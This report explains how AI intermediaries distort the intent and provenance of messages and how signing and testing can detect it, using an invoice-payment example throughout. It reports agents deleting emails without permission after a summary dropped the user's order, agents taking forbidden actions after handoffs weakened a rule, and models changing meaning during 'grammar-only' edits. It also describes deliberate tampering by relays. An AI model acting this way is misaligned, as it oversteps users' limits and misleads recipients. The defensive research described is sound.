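# Preserving a sender's intent and provenance when AI rewrites a message

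## What can change when an AI rewrites a message

AI systems now polish emails before they are sent, translate them, shorten them for busy readers or pass them on to other software. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *From Text to Self* (Fu, Foell and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition by Hancock and colleagues, which covers communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. This is an ordinary part of office work, and writing tasks such as editing, summarising and translating made up more than 40 percent of work-related ChatGPT use between July 2024 and June 2025, according to figures in *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026). Increasingly, the recipient is also an AI agent that acts on the message, for example by paying a bill or granting access, so a mistake in the text can lead to a wrong action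 before any person has read it.

The Delta message is a three-line instruction from a manager to whoever pays the bills.

> 1. Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros.
> 2. Pay only after Priya confirms delivery.
> 3. If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first.

An AI with orders to shorten it returns this:

> Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday.

The short version reads well but contains two errors. It omits Priya's confirmation, so the recipient no longer has to wait for it before paying the invoice. It also changes the meaning of Friday. In the manager's text, a recipient who has heard nothing from Priya must stop and ask on Friday, but in the short version Friday is the payment deadline. If the goods are still in a warehouse on Friday afternoon, a recipient following the short version would pay for them instead of writing to the manager, as the original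 three lines require.

Yet every word of the short version comes from the manager's text, in the same order, so a check for invented names or numbers would find none.

In this example, the manager is the sender, the AI that shortens the text is the intermediary, and the person or agent that reads or acts on the result is the recipient.

### Where the rewriting happens

Sometimes an AI rewrites a message before it is sent, and the sender sees the result first. The sender's review is the safeguard at this point, but it is a weak one if the new version sounds better than the original. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user drafts a mild post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" in education and clicks "Improve my post". The new version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI", and the user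 finds it more engaging and publishes it. LinkedIn offered a feature of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it. In the paper's experiments, nine language models were asked to improve real posts on contested topics. The models pushed opinions in particular directions despite explicit instructions to preserve the voice and meaning.

Messages can also be rewritten in transit. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues study a chain of agents in which only the orchestrator reads the user's request. It writes a brief, a relay passes the brief on, worker agents propose settings, and a final agent merges the proposals into a decision. A requirement can be lost at each hand-over. People make such errors too. Liu and colleagues give the example of the confused spokesperson who announced in 1989 that East Germany's borders were opening "immediately, without delay", hours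 before the Berlin Wall fell. Errors in transit are hard to notice because there may be nobody in the chain who sees both the original message and the version that arrives. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) makes this point about AI relays in general, but bases it on research on people and presents it as an implication still to be tested on deployed systems.

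Rewriting on the recipient's side includes the summary at the top of an inbox and the "Explain this post" button on the social network X. The recipient can usually click through to the full text and check the summary against it, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading the full text.

Liu and colleagues model the writing and reading of a message together. One call to a language model writes an argument from a position on a five-point scale, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and a separate call reads the argument and identifies the position. Under default settings, none of the nine models recovered the starting position more than 70 percent of the time. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggests that both writing and reading contribute to these mismatches.

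### Why the approved text counts as the original

A message written with an assistant's help exists in several versions, and anyone checking for changes has to treat one of them as the original. In a one-week diary study of people using AI writing tools, Fu and colleagues used a form with separate boxes for what the participant first typed, what the AI returned, and what the participant finally sent. The original should be the version the sender approved, even if an AI wrote most of it.

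The first draft is a poor standard for comparison because it contains things the sender later decided to change. Suppose the manager types a limit of 4,000 euros, remembers the freight charge, and raises the limit to 5,000 before sending. Comparing the message with the draft would show a changed amount, even though only the manager changed it.

Two commercial law texts from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) also set rules that don't depend on who composed the words. The *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2001), a template for national laws, defines an electronic signature by its ability to identify the signatory and indicate the signatory's "approval of the information" in the message. A draft consolidating UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce (UNCITRAL, 2026) requires the information in an original to have stayed intact since it was "first generated"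 "in its final form". Writers seem to take a similar view. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises work by Draxler and colleagues, who found that people feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

The drawback of this choice is that no later comparison can catch a change the manager missed before sending. If the manager glances at the shortened version and presses send, "by Friday" becomes the original, and a recipient who pays on Friday has done as the manager told them. The UNCITRAL draft assigns responsibility in a similar way for contracts. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome is not by itself an excuse. Under a further provision, however, the other party may not rely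 on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known this.

### Wording, sender, facts and intent

A message has four properties that an AI rewrite can preserve or lose separately. The exact wording is preserved if the same characters arrive, and the sender's identity is preserved if the recipient can still establish who issued the message. The factual content is the names, amounts, dates and events in the message. The intent is what the sender wants done, within what limits and on what conditions.

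Perfect wording doesn't prove who sent a message, because anyone who has seen the three lines can copy them. Readers have often relied on style as well, and software that attributes anonymous texts to authors analyzes style through function words, sentence rhythm and punctuation. An AI rewrite is likely to smooth over those features. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) investigates how much everyday AI assistance weakens them when writers aren't trying to hide their identity. Whether a message sounds like the manager is therefore weak evidence of who sent it.

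Nor does an established identity make the facts right. The manager may be mistaken about Delta having sent an invoice at all.

Most problems with rewriting arise when the new version keeps the facts but loses the sender's intent. For example, the summary "Delta has an invoice outstanding, the limit is 5,000 euros, and Priya handles delivery confirmation" agrees with the manager's text but contains no instructions about what to do or not do. Similarly, Wang and colleagues, whose study Chen and colleagues review, found that when agents handed work to one another, the summaries kept the facts but lost the markers that restricted how the next agent could use them.

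A rewrite can also change the wording and preserve the intent. This version is faithful, though it fails any test for identical text: "Once Priya confirms delivery, settle Delta's bill (maximum 5,000 euros). No word from her by Friday? Check with me before you pay." Unchanged text can also lose the sender's meaning. If a relay holds the three lines over a weekend and delivers them on Monday, the recipient will read "Friday" as a date one week later than the sender meant.

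### Loss, tampering and the six distortions

Chen and colleagues distinguish two causes of change that look identical to the recipient. Loss is unintended, as when an agent leaves a requirement out of a summary or a relay drops it to save space. Tampering is deliberate, as when an intermediary rewrites a requirement on the way or someone plants a document falsely stating that the requester has revised it. A clerk at Delta who wanted early payment could type "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday", and the recipient would see the same message that the careless summariser produced.

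The cause of a change matters because loss and tampering need different remedies. Writing requirements out explicitly, in a form that a person or a program can check, helps against loss. A forger can fill in the same form, so preventing tampering requires protecting the text itself. But that protection will preserve a list of requirements even if the list is incomplete.

An AI rewrite can distort the Delta message in six ways. Where the table shows only one line, the manager's other lines are unchanged.

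| Distortion | Altered Delta message | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros." Lines 2 and 3 are gone. | The recipient pays for goods that may never have arrived. |
| Changed value | Line 1: "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 50,000 euros." | An invoice for 30,000 euros falls within the limit. |
| Changed force | Line 2: "It would be good to hear from Priya before you pay." | An order has become advice, and a recipient in a hurry skips it. |
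| Added instruction | A new line 4: "Use Delta's new bank account, shown below." | The money goes to an account the manager never mentioned. |
| False sender | The same three lines, from an impostor using the manager's name. | "Ask me first" now directs questions to the impostor. |
| Wrong reading made before signing | Line 1: "Please pay Delta 5,000 euros." The manager's own software then signs this version. | Delta receives 5,000 euros for an invoice of 4,200, on a message with a valid signature. |

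Several of these changes can occur together. The shortened version drops a condition and also adds an instruction by setting a payment deadline that the manager never gave. Most of the changes can be accidental or deliberate. Even a false sender can be an accident, as when an inbox digest reports the manager's order as "Priya: please pay Delta's invoice". In their experiments on tampering, Chen and colleagues used a scripted relay that weakened a requirement to advice, relaxed a threshold, dropped an exception or removed the requirement entirely. These changes are close to the first three rows of the table.

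One change, unlike the rest, happens before signing. Software misreads the sender's text while turning it into something else, such as a form or a list of requirements, and then signs that instead of the sentences the sender approved. Some misreadings begin with a real ambiguity. If Delta's invoice comes to 6,000 euros, "up to 5,000" could mean paying 5,000 of it or paying nothing. A person would probably ask which was meant, but software that has to fill in a field will choose one reading, and the signature then covers that choice. Chen and colleagues write that "extraction is the trust boundary", where extraction is the step at which a model reads the requirements out of the request.

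### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash. According to the entry for *message digest* (another name for a hash) in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changing a single bit of the input yields a completely different result. Changing 5,000 to 5,001 in the Delta message, or adding a space, therefore produces a hash that looks nothing like the old one. NIST also expects an approved hash function to make it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. Comparing hashes shows whether a text has changed but not how much the change matters, because correcting a typo alters the hash as drastically as deleting a condition. Anyone can compute a hash, so an intermediary that alters the message can attach a new hash that matches the altered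 text.

A digital signature closes that gap. The sender's software computes it from the message and a secret number called the private key, so it is different from a typed name or a picture of handwriting. If someone alters the message, the old signature no longer matches, and nobody can make a new one without the private key. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), a signature lets a recipient detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signatory, and later show a third party that the signature came from the claimed signatory. Signature schemes can weaken over time. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, but said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include the signature standard above.

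The public key is the counterpart of the private key. The sender can publish it, and anyone who has it can check the sender's signatures but can't use it to make them. The recipient still needs good grounds for believing that a given public key belongs to the manager, because an impostor who passes off another key as the manager's will pass every later check. NIST therefore treats assurance of identity as a separate requirement. The private key must also stay secret, even from the AI in an AI channel, because an intermediary with access to the manager's key could sign its own rewrite. In the design that Chen and colleagues propose, ordinary code does the signing and no model has access to the key.

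### What a recipient needs in order to notice

"Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday" looks like an ordinary request, and the recipient can't tell from it that the original mentioned Priya. To detect a distortion, the recipient needs something trustworthy to compare the message with and a way to compare them.

The message has to be compared with something the intermediary cannot alter undetected, such as a signed copy of the original or a phone call to the manager. An unsigned copy sent by the same route is not enough. Chen and colleagues tested that case with a scripted relay that replaced a requirement in an unsigned list. Code at the receiving end then checked the final decision against the forged requirement, and in most runs a decision that broke the user's real requirement went through.

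How to compare the two versions depends on what the intermediary was allowed to do. If it was only supposed to carry the text, checking the signature is enough. If it was supposed to shorten or translate the text, even a faithful rewrite will fail a signature check because the characters have changed, so the meanings have to be compared before the payment is made. A person can read the two versions side by side. Code can test particular conditions, such as whether the amount is at most 5,000 euros and whether Priya has confirmed. A second AI model can look for differences, though it may misread the text as the first one did.

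Detecting a false sender or a misreading made before signing requires a different kind of reference. An impostor's three lines match the manager's exactly, so the recipient has to check the signature against a public key they got by another route. If the misreading happened before signing, the signed text is itself wrong, and the only useful checks are to compare it with the words the manager approved and to ask the manager.

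## Measuring how much an AI intermediary distorts

How much an AI changes a message depends largely on the task. A good model told to copy twelve facts into a new format can do so six times over and lose almost nothing, while a model told to summarise a long working session may drop most of the user's standing instructions. Published loss rates range from zero to over 90 percent, and a rate from one channel is a poor guide to another unless the task, model and scoring method are all similar.

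### Polishing

Tsirtsis and colleagues measure how an AI rewrite shifts the opinion in a post by scoring the post before and after. The score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and is computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each topic, the researchers averaged the embeddings of human texts already labelled "in favour" and did the same for those labelled "against". A new post scores high if its embedding lies closer to the "in favour" average than to the "against" average. Five classifiers, each built on a different embedding model, score every post, and the more accurate ones get more weight. The bias of a rewrite is the AI version's score minus the original's, so a rewrite that moves a post from 0.60 to 0.75 has a bias of +0.15.

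The nine models improved real tweets on six topics and drafted posts from single-sentence arguments on eight. Abortion appears in both collections, so there were 13 topics in all. The models received each text with three wordings of the request and produced five outputs for each wording.

For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the edits moved tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where they moved tweets towards "against". The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may be a general pull towards approval. The other models behaved in much the same way, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias. When the researchers asked the models directly for their views, the answers correlated only moderately (0.41) with the bias in the edits. On atheism, the models gave favourable answers but still moved other people's tweets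 towards "against".

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average bias. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the original opinion. If ν = 0.6 and m = 0.8, a post at 0.9 falls to 0.84 and a post at 0.3 rises to 0.36, so the average bias is zero even though the AI changed both opinions. Over many exchanges, the AI has the same effect as an extra neighbour who never changes their mind. In simulations on real network data, small biases grew into much larger shifts in average opinion.

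The stance score has nothing to measure in the Delta message, because an order to pay an invoice is neither for nor against anything.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared AI edits with writers' own revisions. They used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions: revise generally, make minimal edits, fix only the grammar, complete the essay or expand it.

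They then compared the embeddings of the drafts before and after revision. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no human essay lay. The models produced large shifts even when told to make minimal edits. One student had written, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku returned "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready", and added that this would hold until the cars could be introduced efficiently. The edit reverses the comparison, deletes "perhaps" and adds a condition the student never wrote. The argument also no longer makes sense, because America would seem to be ready if the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

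The size of these shifts probably doesn't generalize to an ordinary grammar checker. The models were given the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, so a model that changed a claim may have been following a comment despite being told to fix only grammar. Embedding distance also reflects changes in style as well as meaning. The single sentence from Claude Haiku is better evidence of damage than the distances, because anyone can see what went wrong in it.

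The same researchers ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 45 of them without AI and 55 with GPT-4o mini available. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to report that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and 28 of the 55 used it little or not at all for the text itself. People without a firm view may have been more willing to let the model write, which would account for some of the neutral essays.

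### Repeated editing

Long documents pass through an AI many times, and checking each version by hand takes about as long as doing the work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) score such work without an answer key by pairing every edit in their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, with one that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per spending category, then merges the files back in date order in a fresh session, without the original. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. The benchmark has 310 work environments across 52 fields, all built on real documents, and the main experiment strings together ten round trips, or 20 edits.

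The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field because simpler methods failed. Their recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40, 40 and 20 percent. A recipe loses many points if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but none if it becomes 0.2 kilograms. Generic similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these programs' scores. A generic similarity score would therefore be a bad way to monitor a channel that carries amounts and dates.

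After one round trip, the three best of the 19 models preserved 94 to 97 percent of the document. After ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 71.5 percent, an average loss of about 25 percent. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50 percent. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the documents drew attention to them. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold for readiness, a score of 98 percent after 20 edits, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading, writing and running code made the results slightly worse.

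Short tests are poor predictors of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly tied after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1 percent, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1 percent. The loss also doesn't compound at a steady rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 percent on its first round trip. At that rate, it would have had 72 percent left after ten, but it kept more.

These were the frontier models of April 2026, and the results within one family suggest that the figures will soon be out of date. GPT-5 finished at 48.3 percent, GPT-5.1 at 60.5, GPT-5.2 at 66.1 and GPT-5.4 at 71.5. The benchmark is public, so anyone planning to rely on a newer model can use it to test that model.

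The round trip is also a quick check on translation. If someone translates the Delta message into Spanish and back, and the result no longer mentions Priya, one of the two steps dropped her name. A message that comes back intact is weaker evidence, because the second step can reverse an error made in the first. If the Spanish turned "only after Priya confirms" into a polite suggestion and the English turned it back into an order, the test would miss the change, even though the Spanish reader would have received only a suggestion.

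### Copying a message down a chain

People often compare AI relays to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered sentence ends as nonsense. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested whether this happens when each relay is told to pass on everything. A template builds each test message from twelve invented facts, such as the owner of a ticket, a deadline in days, a port number, the order in which two systems must move, and a ban on rolling back a database. The first relay receives this brief and writes it out in a set format. Each later relay receives only the previous message and rewrites it in full, for six hops in all.

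To score a message, a strong model reads it and answers twelve questions, and may answer "unknown". A program then compares the answers with the facts used to fill the template, and recall is the share of answers that are correct. The same strong model answers the questions in every condition, so a relay's own skill at answering them doesn't affect the score.

Zeng compared five formats and two relays. One of the formats was JSON, a standard way to write data as named fields. The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the weak one was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The table covers the 50 briefs that both relays handled.

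| Format | The Delta limit in this format | Strong relay: recall after six hops | Weak relay: points lost from first to sixth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Pay Delta's invoice, 5,000 euros at most. | 0.998 | 21.8 |
| Prose, with an order to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly | Pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros. | 1.000 | 14.5 |
| JSON with six fixed keys | "constraints": "Delta invoice, up to 5,000 euros" | 0.997 | 4.7 |
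| Subject, predicate, object | Delta invoice / has limit / 5,000 euros | 0.985 | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | delta_invoice_limit: 5000 | 0.977 | 14.2 |

On the full set of 100 briefs, the strong relay kept recall at 0.973 or higher in every format. Nearly all of the small loss came at the first hop, when the relay turned prose into the format. Recall for key-value messages, for example, fell to about 0.973 at that hop and stayed there. A capable model can easily copy a complete message that is already in a stable format. When each relay also had to analyse which item was most urgent before passing the brief on, messages grew by 24 to 53 percent, but recall changed by less than two points. Ordinary prose with an added instruction to keep every fact did as well as JSON and used about a quarter fewer tokens.

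The weak relay lost information both when it converted prose into a rigid format and on later hops. After one hop, recall was 0.96 for prose with the exactness order, 0.80 for JSON and 0.77 for key-value lines. After that, JSON kept its content far better than the other formats, rising from fourth place to second and ending at about 0.75. Prose with the exactness order ended at 0.82 and the subject-predicate-object lines at 0.61. Zeng attributes JSON's stability to its fixed keys, which give every fact a permanent place, whereas in the key-value format the relay makes up its own keys. The test included only one fixed-key format, so the result could also reflect how much JSON was in the model's training data. The two relays also differ in family, size and software, so the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

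The weak relay lost a quarter of the facts but kept the brackets and keys in order, and only 1 percent of its JSON messages were invalid. A program that only checks for valid JSON would have accepted almost all of those messages.

Zeng then introduced an error into the weak relay's chains. After the third hop, each chain continued as two copies, one with the owner's true name and one in which a program had replaced it with another plausible name. At the sixth hop, the false name remained in 83 to 100 percent of the altered copies, depending on the format, and the true name remained in 86 to 100 percent of the unaltered copies.

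The two ranges are so close because a relay cannot tell which name is correct. It sees only the message it receives, it is instructed to re-issue everything, and no other fact in the brief implies who the owner is. If the Delta message reaches the third agent with a limit of 50,000 euros, that agent will pass on 50,000 as reliably as it would 5,000, and a better copier would pass on the wrong figure more reliably. The false name did not measurably damage the other eleven facts in any format, though the data do not rule out a loss of up to 13 points in free prose. Zeng did not test errors that the rest of a message could expose, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. A relay instructed to check for such errors might catch some of them.

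### When agents summarise and decide

The strong relay's result holds for copying, but agents in real systems usually do something else with the messages they receive, which can cause large losses.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, passed 200 multiple-choice exam questions through chains of GPT-4.1 mini calls. Only the first stage saw the question, and every later stage worked from the message it received. Accuracy was 90.7 percent with a single call, 41.2 percent with two stages, 43.5 percent with three and 22.5 percent with five, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The format of the message also affected accuracy. On 50 of the questions, three-stage chains scored 75.2 percent when they passed along a probability for each answer and 58.1 percent when they passed along free prose.

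Zeng attributes the difference from the copying experiment to the task, because the stages in this chain transformed the content. The two scores also measure different things, since a stage can lose an exam question by omitting one answer option while keeping most of the facts. Ao and colleagues prove that, unless new information enters from outside, a chain of agents can't decide better than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything the chain started with. This limit applies to both experiments. If the first summary of the Delta message omits Priya, a reviewer added further down the chain can't restore her without opening the original or asking the manager.

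The text a rewriting model is given seems to matter more than the rewording itself. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents share evidence to solve a problem together. Replacing each original evidence sentence with a neutral AI paraphrase lowered their accuracy by at most 2 points. When a model instead extracted claims from the agents' messages without access to the original sentences, accuracy fell by 23 to 58 points.

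*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) measures how often AI agents lose a fact that changes what the rules require. The agents play bank analysts who check new customers, and each case contains a fact that obliges them to escalate it or shows that they shouldn't. An agent working alone lost none of the facts it had found, since it made no handoffs. When the fact had to cross two handoffs and the agents ran on a model with 32 billion parameters, a three-stage pipeline lost 9 of 16 facts, and an orchestrator with sub-agents lost 22 of 26. With GPT-4.1 mini, the same designs lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18. The counts are small, and the test may count some paraphrases as losses because it looks for set terms in the handoff text, but the orchestrator's gap between 85 percent and 6 percent is too wide to explain that way.

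A lost warning sign let a risky customer through, and a lost finding that cleared someone's name caused a needless escalation. A channel owner who checks only for payments that should have been stopped will miss those that were wrongly blocked.

Newer models lose details at handoffs too. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has an orchestrating agent build other agents, using sub-agents for the coding. It traces failures to their source and counts a handoff loss only if the orchestrator knew a required detail and no message to any sub-agent contained it. By that strict rule, 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent) had a handoff loss, mostly in compliance review. The affected compliance builds scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others.

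Rules about how to do a task are easier to lose than the task itself. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to take in, many systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's order. The summaries still included the task, so the agent kept working and nothing seemed wrong.

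In a larger test with 15 such orders, compaction preserved 17 percent of them on average. Retention depended heavily on the length of the conversation, reaching about 90 percent in one of the three settings at 10,000 tokens (very roughly 7,500 words) and falling steadily as the conversation grew to 100,000. The Delta message is therefore much more likely to survive than the 17 percent average suggests if it is sent on its own. That average is a better estimate if the same three lines sit at the top of a month-long thread that an AI then condenses. When Wang and colleagues kept the orders in a separate list outside the summary, retention rose above 90 percent in all three settings.

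Most such losses leave no false statement behind, so a check for contradictions would find few of them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, used a model to judge whether summaries had preserved, dropped or contradicted 269 of the users' constraints. The model found that only 3 were contradicted.

A rewrite can also weaken a rule while still mentioning it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks with an obstacle, such as a rule against sending out a document before a security review. One agent identified the obstacle correctly, another wrote a handoff, and a third, which saw only the handoff, chose what to do. When the handoff stated the obstacle plainly, the third agent never took the forbidden action. When the writer's job was to leave the missing approval for someone to sort out later,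 76.7 percent of handoffs weakened or lost the rule, and the third agent took the forbidden action in 60.8 percent of runs. In a typical case, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

The researchers repaired damaged handoffs one element at a time to see which repairs prevented the forbidden action. Without repair, 81.2 percent of runs ended in that action. Restoring the missing requirement alone lowered this only to 73.4 percent, while restoring an explicit label to stop lowered it to zero. For the Delta message, this suggests that "Priya handles delivery confirmation" would protect the manager much less than "do not pay yet".

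Those percentages come from handoffs designed to put pressure on the rule, and the third agent was told not to let mere caveats stop it. The tests show how the damage happens, but it may happen less often in ordinary traffic. A more widely applicable result is that light summarising weakened the rule in 25 percent of handoffs, yet none of those runs ended in the forbidden action. Someone judging the channel by outcomes alone would have found no problem, even though a less careful agent might have taken the forbidden action after receiving one of the weakened handoffs.

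### What each score misses

Embedding distance, stance scores and question-answer recall each detected real distortions in these studies, but none on its own would protect the Delta message. Stance scores are of no use for it, so the table compares the other two measures on the six distortions. The entries for embedding distance are predictions based on how the measure works, since nobody has tested it on these exact sentences.

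| Distortion | Embedding distance | Question-answer recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Shifts, but a harmless shortening shifts it too. | Detects it if a question asks about the condition. |
| Changed value | Hardly moves, because 5,000 and 50,000 occur in similar sentences. | Detects it. |
| Changed force | Moves a little. | Misses it if the question asks only what the message mentions. |
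| Added instruction | Shifts, with no sign of what is new. | Misses it unless a question asks about something the original left out. |
| False sender | No change, as the text is identical. | Misses it. |
| Wrong reading made before signing | Useful only if the approved text is the reference. | Detects it if the questions come from the approved text. |

The faithful rewording from earlier, "Once Priya confirms delivery, settle Delta's bill", would probably be further from the original than a version that adds a zero to the amount. A threshold strict enough to reject the extra zero would then also reject good paraphrases.

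Recall depends on the questions used to test it. Suppose an AI rewrites an order not to pay until Priya confirms delivery as "It would be good to hear from Priya before you pay". Someone reading the rewrite can still correctly answer "Who should confirm delivery?", even though the order has become advice. Asking "May the recipient pay straight away?" reveals the change, because the answer is no for the original and yes for the rewrite.

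A reader can also give a wrong answer even when the message contains everything it needs. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries and asked for one entry. The model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 once it had more room to reason.

### Testing a channel

The owner of a channel can borrow Zeng's method and adapt it to orders and conditions. The work goes in this order:

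1. Write a template with slots for names, amounts, dates, conditions, prohibitions and fallbacks, and let a program fill them with invented values. The right answers then exist before any AI sees the message. Vary the phrasing, and match the length and surroundings of real traffic, including the long email thread if there usually is one.
2. Write closed questions for every slot, without giving the answers away. "Does Priya have to confirm?" invites a yes from a reader that has never heard of Priya. Add a few questions to which the right answer is "the message doesn't say", so that inventions show up.
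3. Send the messages through the channel with the model, the prompt and the number of hops it uses in practice, and keep every output.
4. Have a separate model answer the questions from the output alone, and then from the original as a control. If it gets a question wrong on the original, the question or the reader is at fault. Zeng left out this control, which means that some of the loss at the first hop may be misreading.
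5. Score each type of fact separately, and read the failures by hand along with a sample of the passes.

This is how the score sheet would look for the Delta message and its shortened version, "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday".

| Question | Type | Right answer | Answer from the short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose invoice is it? | Name | Delta's | Delta's |
| What is the most the recipient may pay? | Value | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
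| What must happen before payment? | Condition | Priya confirms delivery | Unknown |
| May the recipient pay straight away? | Force | No | Yes |
| When must the recipient ask the manager first? | Fallback | If Priya hasn't confirmed by Friday | Unknown |
| What is the payment deadline? | Invention | The message gives none | Friday |

The message scores two out of two on names and values and zero out of four on everything else. A single average would be 33 percent, but adding ten more questions about names and amounts, all answered correctly, would raise it to 75 percent without making the message any less dangerous.

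Suppose the owner would refuse to run a channel that loses 2 percent of conditions. If the true rate is 2 percent, the chance that n different messages, each with one condition, all come through intact is 0.98 to the power n. For 50 messages that chance is 36 percent, so a clean result would be weak evidence. The chance first falls below 5 percent at 149 messages, so if all 149 conditions survive, the owner can reject a loss rate of 2 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

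Spotting a lost fact is easier than measuring how often rewrites lose one. If 3 of 150 messages lose a fact, the observed rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 percent. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 messages. These numbers apply to each type of fact separately, so if only 30 of 149 messages contain a prohibition, the sample tests only 30 prohibitions. Running 15 messages ten times each is also not equivalent to testing 150 messages, because a phrasing that causes an error once may cause it every time.

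At rates this low, the reader's own mistakes can distort the measurement. Zeng's strong reader could have misread as many as 2.7 percent of the answers in some formats, more than the loss the owner is looking for. The owner can remove false alarms by checking the failures by hand, and can estimate how many real losses the reader missed by also checking some of the passes.

The results apply only to the combination of model, prompt and kind of message tested. Li and Wang's two models differed more than tenfold on the same cases, so a new test is needed after switching to a cheaper model or when the provider updates the current one. Comparing two models takes more messages than approving one. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a model that loses 2 percent of conditions and one that loses 4 percent, the owner needs roughly 1,100 messages for each.

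## Signing the original and keeping it attached

Even if a test on 149 messages shows that a channel rarely drops conditions, a recipient still can't tell whether the payment order on the screen has lost one. To let the recipient check, the manager's software has to sign the approved text before the AI handles the message, and the signed text has to stay attached to whatever the AI writes.

The procedure has six steps.

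1. **Fix the text.** The manager sees the three lines exactly as the software will sign them and approves them. Call this text M. If an assistant then changes so much as a comma, the manager has to approve it again.
2. **Put it in canonical form.** Software turns the text into one agreed sequence of bytes, C(M).
3. **Hash it.** The result is h = H(C(M)), a short value that later messages can use to refer to this exact text.
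4. **Sign it.** The software builds a record R, which holds M (or only h) together with the sender, the addressee, the time and a one-time number. It then computes the signature σ = Sign(k, C(R)), where k is the manager's private key.
5. **Send it.** R and σ travel beside the AI's version, M′.
6. **Verify it.** The recipient's software checks σ with the manager's public key and then checks each field of R. Only after that does anyone compare M′ with M.

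### One byte sequence for one text

Two programs can store the same visible text as different bytes. One may end each line with a single invisible character and another with two, and an "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. Either difference would make the signature fail on a message nobody had altered. The usual remedy for JSON records is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields and allows only one way of writing each number and special character (Ghosh, *PCM*, 2026). It doesn't change the letters inside a string, so the channel still needs its own rule for accents and line endings.

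Sloppy parsing also lets an attacker alter a signed record without failing the signature check. Suppose the record has a field "limit" with the value 5,000, and an intermediary inserts a second "limit" of 50,000 in front of it. A checker that keeps the last of two fields with the same name reads 5,000, rebuilds the original bytes and accepts the signature. Payment software that keeps the first field reads 50,000. Ghosh's protocol therefore rejects any record with duplicate field names before checking anything else.

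### What each signed field prevents

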